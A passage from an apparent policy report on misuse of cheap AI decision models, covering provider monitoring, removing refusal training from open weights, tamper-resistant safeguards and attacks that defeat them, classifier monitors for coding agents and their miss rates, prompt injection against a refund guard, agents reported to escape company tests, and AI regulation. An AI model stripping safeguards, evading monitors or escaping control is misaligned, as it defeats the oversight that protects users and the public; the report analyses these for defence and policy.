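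|---|---|---|
| One request | The text, the question and the answer | Little, because the request still reaches the maker's model |
| An account's history | Volume, repeated questions, sudden changes | Which requests came from the same customer |
| Payment and identity | Links to banned accounts; whether a business exists | Almost everything, because the customer pays the reseller |

The maker loses the evidence that narrowed the search most in the invented example. The reseller has the payment details, but it may sell hundreds of models, have no particular reason to study what customers ask Jev, and keep no copy of their requests. If each company sees only part of the evidence, neither may have enough to close an account.

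Contracts can solve part of this problem. A maker could require each reseller to label each customer's requests with a stable code and to investigate when the maker reports a code. The maker could then follow a pattern of requests without learning the customer's name. Anthropic's policy already formally binds resellers' customers, but enforcing it still depends on the companies sharing information. A customer banned by one reseller can also try another unless the companies share information about bans.

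Identity checks can miss a criminal who has stolen a real company's login, because the account has a genuine business name, a good payment record and perhaps years of honest history. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) notes that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. In those cases, a change in the pattern of requests is more useful than the account holder's identity.

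### The privacy cost of looking closer

To see patterns in what customers ask, a provider has to keep records or analyse requests as they arrive. If a bank screened a million payments a day through a service that kept requests for 30 days, the service would hold details of 30 million payments at any moment. The people who made those payments would have had no say in this, and a thief who broke into the service could steal all the records.

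Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets out a policy, effective 9 June 2026, of keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days for safety purposes. The policy applied on every platform that offered the models, even to organisations whose agreements had previously allowed zero retention. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement, developed with more than 100 customers, that stores the data in cloud systems under the customer's control. Eligible customers could return to zero retention on two of the models until the new system was ready. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that, by 23 November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

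OpenAI is also trying to detect misuse while protecting customers' data. In August it introduced Private Safety Processing for this purpose, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026). The companies have a commercial reason to find a compromise. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that large firms are limiting their use of advanced models because they worry about what happens to their information.

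Records held by the customer work well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose login has been stolen wants the thief caught and will share its records. Such records are less useful when the customer is the criminal, who could delete them, although the provider might still run automatic checks before the data is stored. A sensible provider might let established companies hold their own records and keep the records for new accounts itself.

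Decision models may allow another compromise, because a request separates the question from the text being judged. A provider could delete the text immediately and keep only the questions, the number of times each account asked them and the payment details. For the bank, the record might be a dozen questions and a daily count, with no customer names. But the provider could no longer tell whether the texts were sales leads or stolen emails, or search its records for a victim's name after a fraud.

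### Removing safety training from open weights

This monitoring is impossible when someone runs a model privately. For chat models, the remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which people can remove cheaply. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reduced the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1% for less than $200. Two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's tests complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. Size also offers little protection. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reports similar experiments on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

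Altering a model to remove its refusals can damage its performance and may also change how it makes unrelated decisions. That could matter to someone who wanted to use an altered chat model to sort people. But a decision model doesn't need the alteration, because it never refused requests.

### Can a safeguard survive in the weights?

Researchers have looked for protections that would last after release, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that attackers have nothing to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. To filter out material related to biological weapons, they used a list of terms to flag possible problem documents, then checked those documents with a classifier built on ModernBERT, the small model that Laya also uses.

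The filtered models knew much less about the subject but performed just as well on unrelated tasks. The researchers then attacked their own models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this substantially better than models with protections added after training, which had typically failed within a few dozen steps. By the researchers' measure, filtering improved resistance more than tenfold.

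However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it with the question, as a search tool might. Decision models normally work this way. The fraudster provides the letter, profile or stolen file with every request, so the model only has to judge that material and doesn't need to have memorised anything dangerous.

A maker would also struggle to decide what to filter out of the training data. Text about biological weapons has a specialised vocabulary, but a model learns to recognise money worries from novels, news reports, advice columns and ordinary letters. If a maker removed all of that text, the model couldn't tell an angry customer from a calm one and wouldn't sell.

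Filtering might work in a few narrow cases. The English version of Laya failed in Khmer, which suggests that a developer could make a model useless for sorting messages in a particular language by leaving that language out of its training data. This would also deprive the language's speakers of spam filters and help desks. But a government that wanted to read their messages would probably have plenty of text to teach the model the language.

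The other approach is to train a model so that later alterations fail. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, a program repeatedly simulates an attacker's changes to the weights and then adjusts the original weights so that those changes do less harm. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

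K(θ) + λ × average of S(a(θ))

K measures how badly the model does on useful tasks. Each a is a simulated alteration, a(θ) is the resulting weights, and S measures how much of the forbidden ability the altered model has. λ sets how much the second goal counts relative to the first.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of further training. Qi and colleagues (2024) then found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that small changes to an attack's setup could defeat such safeguards, and that researchers could easily overestimate them. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Yadav and Smith likewise concluded that these defenses are vulnerable to simple attacks.

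Even a method that worked perfectly would have trouble with decision models, because the formula requires a forbidden ability that differs from the useful ones. If the useful task is to find worried writers for a charity and the forbidden one is to find them for a fraudster, K and S measure the same skill, and any change that lowers one raises the other. The model stays useful to both the charity and the fraudster unless λ is large enough to make it useless to both.

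The method might suit a decision model with a distinct specialist skill, such as rating how easily an attacker could exploit a software flaw. The lone hacker described earlier used DeepSeek for that job. But security teams need the same ratings to decide which flaws to repair first, so here too the maker would take the skill away from defenders.

### What a closed service can still do

Most of the remaining safeguards are outside the model and depend on whoever runs it. A closed service can preserve evidence. If a bank identifies 50 victims of the same fraud, investigators could ask the service which account submitted those people's details. A match would be much stronger evidence than any pattern of innocent-looking questions, but it is available only if the service kept the submitted texts, and it usually comes after people have lost money.

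A ban is also slightly more of a burden than paying for a new account, because a fraudster forced to switch to another maker's model would have to find a new probability cut-off. A cut-off that works with one model can fail with another. hev mind found that Jev's users could discard every search result with a probability below 0.1 and lose almost nothing, but the same cut-off on OpenAI's service discarded about a quarter of the relevant documents in one collection.

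A closed service can do very little to stop small jobs. A fraudster with 10,000 names could sort them with Jev in about eight minutes for 21 cents. The account would look like any small business trying out the product, and the fraudster might never use it again.

Identity checks could be more effective against censorship and surveillance than against fraud. A swindler can pose as a sales team, but an interior ministry that wants to screen a country's messages needs a long contract and an enormous volume of requests, both of which are hard to disguise. A provider that knows its customer can decline the contract. Several operators in the surveillance cases in Anthropic's reports appeared to be private contractors, which suggests that governments might respond by working through them. A provider would then need to know whom the contractor was working for, and it could not necessarily learn that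 from the requests or the contractor's credit card.

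## Do cheap decisions help defenders more than attackers?

When a provider can't recognise or stop harmful use, protection depends on the email companies, banks and security teams that face the attack. These defenders have to sort enormous numbers of messages, payments and alerts, and can use the same cheap models to do it. Which side gains more depends on how serious each side's mistakes are and whether anyone can act on a correct answer in time.

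### What defenders already sort

Defenders were using small models long before Jev. *Small world*, by the security company Sophos, explains that security products process billions of events a day, too many to run through a large language model affordably. Sophos instead uses large models to train small ones. In one test, a large model labelled websites that nobody had yet classified, and Sophos trained small models on those labels. The smallest had about 3 million parameters, and the large model had roughly 238 times as many. As Sophos added more labels, the small models' performance approached the large model's. These are a vendor's own results, and sorting websites by category is probably easier than recognising an attack.

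A company like Sophos has little use for a rented decision model, because checking a billion 500-token events a day would cost about $7.7 million a year even at Jev's list price. Decision models offer more to an ordinary company with about a thousand alerts a day and no labelled examples to train on. The Hacker News estimates that Jev could read all 450,000 of such a company's yearly alerts for about $100, including the low-severity ones that security teams often ignore. About 54 of the low-severity alerts each year would be real threats, according to data from the security company Intezer, whose staff wrote the article.

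The article suggests using the model to estimate the probability that each alert is harmless. The program would close alerts that score above 0.97, treat those below 0.6 as likely incidents, and send the rest to a person. But Intezer's figures imply that only about 5,400 of the 450,000 alerts are real incidents, so 98.8% are harmless. A model that gave every alert a 98.8% probability of being harmless would be perfectly calibrated, yet the program would close every alert, including all the real incidents. A company therefore has to check how well a model separates real incidents from harmless alerts, as well as whether its probabilities are accurate.

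The alert may also leave out the evidence that matters, as it did for the infected machines that security software had marked as dealt with. Intezer found them by scanning the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts, and it found about 2,600 active infections in all. Intezer sells deeper investigation, so it benefits from this conclusion, but it checked the machines themselves, which is stronger evidence than most vendors offer.

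*The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) describes a use of Jev outside security, on 9,081 doubtful product matches that human reviewers were never going to get through. It took 13 minutes and cost 32 cents. Many security teams have similar backlogs of alerts, and even a mediocre first sort may be better than leaving them unread.

### Checking what AI agents do

Defenders also have to check what AI agents do, because agents may delete the wrong files or leak private data. Vercel lists risk scoring, guardrails and human review of uncertain cases among Jev's uses, but Vercel's figures cover adoption, speed and cost, not how many dangerous actions Jev catches. Anthropic has published more useful measurements, although it uses a general language model to check agents' actions.

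Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules allow edits inside the user's project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges all other actions. It first answers with a single token, block or allow, which is close to what a decision model does. If the answer is block, the model reviews the action again and reasons before deciding.

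| Test | After the quick check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms but roughly tripled the misses. The 17% figure comes from just 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

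People can be much worse than a classifier at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent and approved or rejected its commands. At one point, the researchers replaced a command on the screen with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic ran the study to support a product decision, and the testers may have been careless because they were not protecting their own work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

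The same product performed much worse in a stress test. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and blocked 19.8% of acceptable actions. Many of the test's 128 scenarios used vaguely worded requests, whereas the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were obvious. Anthropic had found the same weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Some of the missed actions in the stress test may also have been project edits, which aren't sent to the classifier. A company's own results may differ from those of both tests.

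### One million events a day

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, a company handles a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its decision model flags 95% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones. That gives 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alert in 106 is real.

At 500 tokens per event, Jev would charge $21 a day for this sorting. Checking the 10,094 alerts costs much more. If each takes a person five minutes, the company needs about 105 analysts working eight-hour days.

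A second model that rechecks the alerts can reduce the load. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) protects chat models this way. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange, and a more accurate one that needs more compute examines the exchanges the first one flags. At one cent per alert, a second check would cost the company in the example about $101 a day. The table shows two versions of this second check. One is as accurate as the first check and makes unrelated mistakes. The other keeps 89% of the real alerts and 4.7% of the false ones, the proportions in Anthropic's tests on real actions.

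| Arrangement | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Attacks missed | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | 9,999 | 5 | 105 |
| Equally accurate second check | 90 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Second check with Anthropic's proportions | 84 | 471 | 16 | 6 |

If the company has only ten analysts, they can check 960 alerts a day. With one model and no way to rank its alerts, they would find about nine attacks. If the equally accurate second model filtered those alerts first, the analysts could read all 190 that remained and find 90 attacks. The second model would miss some attacks, but the company would still catch about ten times as many as with one model.

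For a company that could hire all 105 analysts, the choice depends on the damage an attack does. If each alert costs $5 to investigate, the equally accurate second check saves about $49,400 a day after paying for the model, but lets through nearly five more attacks each day. The check is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs less than about $10,400 on average. A bank trying to stop $500 frauds should use it. A company whose entire customer database is at risk might do better to pay for the extra analysts, or to have a person review the alerts that the second model would discard with the least confidence.

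### Why a miss costs a defender more

An attacker can discard every doubtful case and still make a profit, as the fraud examples showed, but a defender who does the same may let an attack through. In the bell-curve model used for those examples, a sorter as accurate as the company's first check, if set to flag only 0.01% of the wrong cases instead of 1%, would flag 60 of the 100 right cases and about 100 wrong ones.

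A fraudster choosing victims would do well with that setting. More than a third of the people selected would be viable victims, and the fraudster would lose only the income from the 40 viable victims overlooked. A defender using the same model and setting would miss 40 attacks every day. The defender therefore has to accept many more false alarms and pay for people or other models to deal with them.

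Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of going unnoticed, 14 attempts give better than even odds that at least one will go unnoticed. The hacker who attacked 1,200 websites in autumn 2026 spent about $4 per attempt, so 14 attempts would cost about $56. An attack that goes unnoticed may still fail.

Defenders get more than one chance too, since most break-ins take several steps. If an intruder needs five steps and a model has an independent 50% chance of detecting each one, it has a 97% chance of detecting at least one. That helps a company that monitors its whole network, but the calculation is optimistic. An intruder with a stolen employee login may look normal at every step, and an alert about the last step may arrive after the data has gone. A fraud can also consist of one convincing message and one payment, which leaves the bank only one transfer to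 judge.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

Anyone who writes text for a decision model to judge can word it to get a particular answer, and a program that relies on the model may act on that answer. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that nobody knows how to prevent this completely.

The remedy is to limit what the program may do with fixed permissions and use the model only for advice. Karo and ToxSec (2026), in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*, similarly describe Jev as a cheap sensor for suspicious actions and say it shouldn't authorise them.

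In *The AI-Native If Statement*, the developer Larson (2026) built a guard that works this way. In one test, a customer asks for a $68 refund and an AI agent proposes to pay $680. Ordinary code requires a person's approval for any refund over $100. Jev separately checks whether the payment exceeds the request, and the program applies the stricter result. If misleading text caused Jev to miss the overpayment, the payment would still need a person's approval.

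In the first run, the guard's verdicts matched the expected ones in 7 of 11 cases. The test was very small, but it suggests that Jev shouldn't make such decisions alone. Narrow questions worked better than a request for an overall recommendation. In both cases where an agent was following instructions planted in something it had read, Jev gave a probability of at least 94% that the instructions hadn't come from the user.

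Anthropic also limits what its classifier reads. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. This gives an attacker fewer opportunities to influence the verdict. A spam filter can't use this protection, because it has to read the attacker's message.

Permissions limit a model's harmful actions but don't correct its wrong verdicts. Rescorla's example is a paper with hidden instructions for a model to review it favorably. Similarly, a model that wrongly closes a security alert takes no forbidden action that a rule could block. Random checks won't find many of these mistakes when attacks are rare. In the example of a million events, the first check leaves five attacks among about 990,000 unflagged events. Someone who checked 1,000 of those a day would find one missed attack about every 200 days.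 The company would learn more by regularly planting harmless imitation attacks and counting how many the model flags.

### Who has the advantage

The strongest argument for defenders is that they control the systems under attack. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) collects the views of security specialists who reject predictions of unstoppable AI attacks. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that one of Amodei's warnings doesn't explain how a swarm of AI agents would escape law enforcement or stay on the internet.

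Johnson's article is mainly about agents that escaped from AI companies' tests, so it applies to decision models only by analogy. Monitoring and permissions should limit an attacker who uses a decision model in much the same way as they limit an escaped agent. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, points out in the article that Anthropic's most capable models can't spread across the internet because they need data-centre machines, but that limit doesn't apply to a model like Laya, which fits on a laptop.

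Defenders' greater computing power, which Saxe counts as an advantage, also matters less for decision models, because sorting is so cheap that its cost won't stop many attackers. Defenders can use their extra computing power to check every event several times, but this helps only if later checks catch what earlier ones missed.

Defenders have better training data. A bank that confirms 100 frauds a day collects 36,500 examples a year, while a fraudster with rare targets may have only a handful of successes to learn from. But past examples may not resemble the next attack. Sophos used GPT-4 to create fake Facebook login pages, and the classifier it already had in use rated them almost certainly harmless, scoring them about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious). After Sophos trained the classifier on some of the pages, it scored the others between 0.51 and 0.82. Defenders can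 adapt quickly once they have examples, but new pages may reach some victims before then.

Software makers can also test their code before releasing it and fix flaws before attackers see them. Rescorla accepts that AI may eventually help software makers remove most flaws, but thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because they have similar tools and can find many of the same flaws in existing software before users install the fixes. The makers of widely used software already receive duplicate reports from researchers whose AI tools found the same flaw. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with help from Claude Mythos, but Rescorla notes that it had early access to the model, which most organisations don't get.

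AI could also help defenders rewrite old code in safer languages. Rescorla cites Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which was rewritten in less than two weeks. However, engineers can't easily review that much new code, so it may contain flaws of its own. Rescorla would start with hospitals, power, water and transport, and with widely used open-source software, because many of these are short of money and staff.

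A decision model does little about those shortages. It can rank a hospital's fixes by urgency, but someone still has to install them, perhaps on a machine that can't be switched off during the day. Extra alerts can even make things worse for a hospital with nobody to read them. Attackers don't face the same delay, because a fraudster who finds a promising target can send a message immediately.

Rescorla wrote in July and Johnson in mid-September, so neither could consider the attacks that followed that autumn. Those attacks strained security firms and showed that controlling a system helps less when the people who run it can't keep up. They don't show how much decision models would help either side.

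For now, large defenders probably gain more than attackers from cheap decisions in services such as email and card payments, where one company protects millions of people. They can collect confirmed examples of attacks, block messages automatically and spread the cost of human review across many customers. Small organisations gain much less unless a larger company handles their defence. Attackers may gain more than defenders when searching for the few organisations that are slow to fix security flaws and have nobody watching the alerts, although cheap chat models could already help with that search.

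### Data that could settle the question

Existing tests provide little evidence on whether cheap decisions help defenders more than attackers. paddo notes that TypeSafe's launch evaluations measured how often Jev agreed with GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, not how often it was right, and that TypeSafe hadn't published a calibration curve, which compares the probabilities a model gives with how often its answers are correct. If a model missed the same phishing messages as GPT-6, those shared errors would raise its agreement score.

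Security companies could publish results from live traffic, including attacks found later by other means. Intezer's memory scans are one way to find infections that an alert missed. The companies should report false alarms and misses separately for spam, payment fraud and intrusions, because a model that works well on one may do badly on another. They should also report how long people took to act on correct alerts.

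A company that protects many businesses could test whether cheap sorting prevents harm by turning it on for a random half of them and comparing the two halves' losses. If 2% of businesses normally suffer a serious breach each year, the company would need about 10,800 businesses in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. It would also have to check whether attackers had moved to the half without sorting, which would make the model look more effective than it was.

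The benefit to attackers is harder to measure because nobody has documented an attack that used a decision model. Banks could track how many people each fraud ring contacts for every person who pays. If that number fell sharply while total losses rose, fraudsters would probably be choosing their targets better. Investigators could then look for decision models on any computers they seized.

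## Laws and controls on release, hosting and access

A government can intervene when a developer releases a model, when a website hosts it, when a company sells access to it, or after someone has used it to do harm. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on release with large language models in mind, and these rules mostly don't apply to small decision models. The laws that apply to a fraudster who uses a decision model are mainly older ones on fraud, hacking and personal data.

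### What the EU asks of model makers

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on releasing models. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is now in force. The amendments delayed several deadlines, but they rolled back nothing that already applied, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the changes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current duties for makers of general-purpose models:

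| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with "systemic risk", open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
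| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a maker must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the maker can't charge for the model. A company that publishes weights and also sells a hosted version may need legal advice on whether it qualifies.

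Only the last row of the table has much to do with misuse, and it fits open weights badly. A maker can test a model before publishing its weights, but protecting them from theft is pointless once they are public, and the maker will hear about a serious incident only if somebody reports it.

The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. Makers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

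The Commission has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Le Fil IA counted 20 alternatives to Jev in about four weeks. At that rate, there would be 260 decision models a year, or about seven for each member of the unit. The Commission seems to be concentrating on the biggest companies instead, which is sensible. In late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

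### The compute thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations such as an addition) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

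A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to process the text, and the training program uses about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Laya has roughly 0.4 billion parameters, and ModernBERT, the model underneath it, learned from 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (0.4 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²¹ operations

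That is about a twentieth of the lower threshold and one part in 2,000 of the higher one. The same formula gives the amount of text that would take other models over each threshold:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²³ | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.4 billion | 42 trillion | 4,200 trillion |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4.2 trillion | 420 trillion |
| Clef-flash | 9 billion | 1.9 trillion | 185 trillion |
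| Clef | 27 billion | 0.6 trillion | 62 trillion |

Developers often train recent chat models on more than ten trillion tokens, so even Qwen3.5-4B probably exceeds the lower threshold. A model of Clef's size could come fairly close to the higher threshold, but the others are far below it.

The Commission could amend the systemic-risk threshold, and the Act requires it to do so when the technology makes that necessary. But a threshold low enough to catch Laya would also catch many harmless research models. When the Commission set the lower threshold, it chose a higher figure than it had first proposed because its examples of models below 10²³ came from universities and research non-profits, which it didn't think the Act should cover.

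### Does the Act cover a model that writes no text?

A decision model generates neither language nor pictures, so it fails the European Commission's simple test for a general-purpose AI model. It still counts as one in the exceptional case that it shows significant generality and does a wide range of tasks well. The Commission also exempts models that pass the test but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech.

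None of the Commission's examples resembles Jev. The examples that can't generate language or pictures are all narrow systems for playing chess or video games or modelling the weather. A decision model can sort support tickets and also screen payments, which looks like a wide range of tasks, but its maker could argue that it does one task, choosing from a list, on different material. The Commission says it focuses on language generation because models trained for it can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A decision model can't communicate much, but one made from a chat model keeps most of the chat model's knowledge. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

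Another rule usually exempts a company that builds its decision model on somebody else's chat model. A company that alters a general-purpose model takes on a maker's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Geuter and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B on about 260,000 example decisions. If each example were 1,000 tokens long, that would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a third of 10²³ is almost 700 times as many. The maker of the original chat model keeps its own duties, but it may not know that the decision model exists.

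A court ruling on whether Jev is a general-purpose model would have little effect on misuse. If it were one, TypeSafe would have to document it and summarise its training data. That could help a customer who wants to know why the model makes mistakes, but it would not stop a fraudster from using the model to sort names.

### The American safety review

Congress has passed no equivalent law. The Trump administration runs a review programme for highly capable models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the programme as secretive and "voluntary in name only", since companies that refuse to take part risk export controls or some other intervention. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in August that the programme apparently excluded open-weight models. He attributes this partly to lobbying led by Nvidia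 and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association.

MacCarthy thinks the exclusion is a mistake. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered another company's systems during a security test because a contractor had misconfigured the test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. He points out that it would be strange to test that version less rigorously because Meta intends to give it away.

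The usual objection is that anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights, so testing the original model reveals little about the version criminals will use. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training a copy on their outputs. That is true, but the company hosting a closed model has some chance of noticing. OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss is a better answer to the objection, because the tester can first alter the model as an attacker would and then test the result.

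MacCarthy wants Congress to make reviews mandatory, with a ban on dangerous models that fail. Mandatory reviews would delay open developers' releases and add expense, and the delay would hurt a two-person startup much more than Meta. But a review programme for the most capable models would not cover decision models, and expanding it to include them would mean reviewing models that people build as weekend projects.

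A law that required government permission to publish weights could also violate the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can't read weights that way, so the ruling may not extend to them. The protections in a licensing system could resemble those the Supreme Court once imposed on film censors, who had to decide quickly and justify any refusal in court. A review with no deadline and no appeal would be much more vulnerable to a lawsuit.

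### Export controls after publication

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information to foreigners. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered that any foreign person, even inside the United States, would need a licence to use Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the order was the first US export control on an AI model instead of on the chips that train it. Lawyers have since debated whether using a model on somebody else's server is an export.

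An order like that can't work on published weights because nobody can switch them off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". US export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can freely obtain. The Biden administration's controls on model weights, announced in January 2025, excluded published weights for much the same reason. In May 2025, the Commerce Department said it would rescind those controls.

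Governments still have some leverage only before a model is published and over the supply of computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule adding controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that let customers use computing power remotely, as summarised by the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule could slow a company training the successor to GLM-5.3, but it does nothing to control a model as small as Laya.

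The government could instead require a licence to publish weights that foreigners might download, which in practice means all published weights. An article in Just Security argues that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, "destroying the core of open access". It adds that such controls would do little about misuse by Americans, and favours judging models one at a time. Identity checks would burden small developers most, because they have no staff to do them.

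Critics disagree about how much export controls achieve elsewhere. An August 2026 article in Just Security accepts that the controls still cause delays in areas such as chipmaking equipment, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI when so many people share and adapt open models. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally sceptical of regulation, wants governments to abandon export controls that fail and keep a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread. Either way, delay is more useful against hacking models than against decision models.

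### Hosting sites and bans on named models

MacCarthy's proposed ban would work through the companies that distribute and run models. Attackers who want a banned model would have to download it, probably from a site like Hugging Face, or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to US law.

A hosting site could recognise an exact copy of a banned model by its hash, a short code calculated from the file. But changing a single weight changes the hash. To catch altered copies, the site would have to compare weights or test how each upload behaves, and sites like Hugging Face host huge numbers of fine-tuned models. A strict duty to catch altered copies would push sites to remove anything doubtful, including harmless models that happen to share a base with a banned one. Large platforms could afford the checks more easily than small ones,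 so the duty might also leave fewer places to publish models.

MacCarthy compares the enforcement problem to gun control, which works in many countries even though some criminals still get guns. His other comparison, to copyright infringement, is closer because files are easier to copy than guns. Pirated films are still easy to find after decades of enforcement, but most businesses don't use them. A ban on a dangerous model would probably have a similar effect. Honest companies would stop using it and some lazy criminals would settle for something else, but determined criminals would find a copy.

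How much that matters depends on the size of the model. A government could order a cloud company to cut off anyone running an illegal copy of GLM-5.3, but an illegal copy of Laya could stay on a laptop for years. MacCarthy acknowledges that the main gap is abroad, where US law can't easily reach hosts and cloud companies. He hopes the US and China will cooperate as they already do against scam centres. He would make passing a US review a condition of selling in the American market, partly to give China a reason to take part.

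A government could also ban models by name or country of origin. According to MacCarthy, some US officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models to retaliate against Chinese companies for allegedly training on the outputs of American models. The industry campaigned against the idea, and MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be terrible.

Such a ban would be hard to define and would leave gaps. Cloudflare built Clef on Alibaba's Qwen, so a ban on Qwen might make an American company's product illegal. Lawfare mentions that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model in June, also built on Qwen. Lawmakers would have to decide how much retraining a model needs before it no longer counts as Chinese. Fraudsters in countries without a ban would keep using Qwen.

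The better argument for avoiding particular models is the risk to their users. Rescorla warns that a model from an untrusted maker may behave maliciously even when it runs on the user's own machine, and thinks it is critical to have open-weight models from trusted makers. A ministry could reasonably refuse to screen its payments with a model it distrusts, and it can do so through its own purchasing rules without restricting what other people download.

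### Identity checks and vetted access

The International Center for Law & Economics argued in June that the debate focuses too much on denying chips to rivals and not enough on the places where people use AI, such as cloud services, APIs and identity systems. Makers of hosted models currently decide for themselves how carefully to check most customers. A law could require them to verify who is paying, as banks must.

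The effect of identity checks would depend on how much they raised the price of a false account. In the invented fraud with a million names, replacement accounts at $50 each wiped out the profit only if the service closed every account within about 145 requests, which a fraudster could send in seven seconds at Jev's rate limit. If the checks raised the price to $500, the service could allow about 1,450 requests per account and still wipe out the profit, but it would have only 72 seconds to notice the fraud. The checks would help more with the list of 100 million names and the best sorter, where the limit would rise from 44,000 requests to about 440,000 and the service would have six hours to act instead of 37 minutes.

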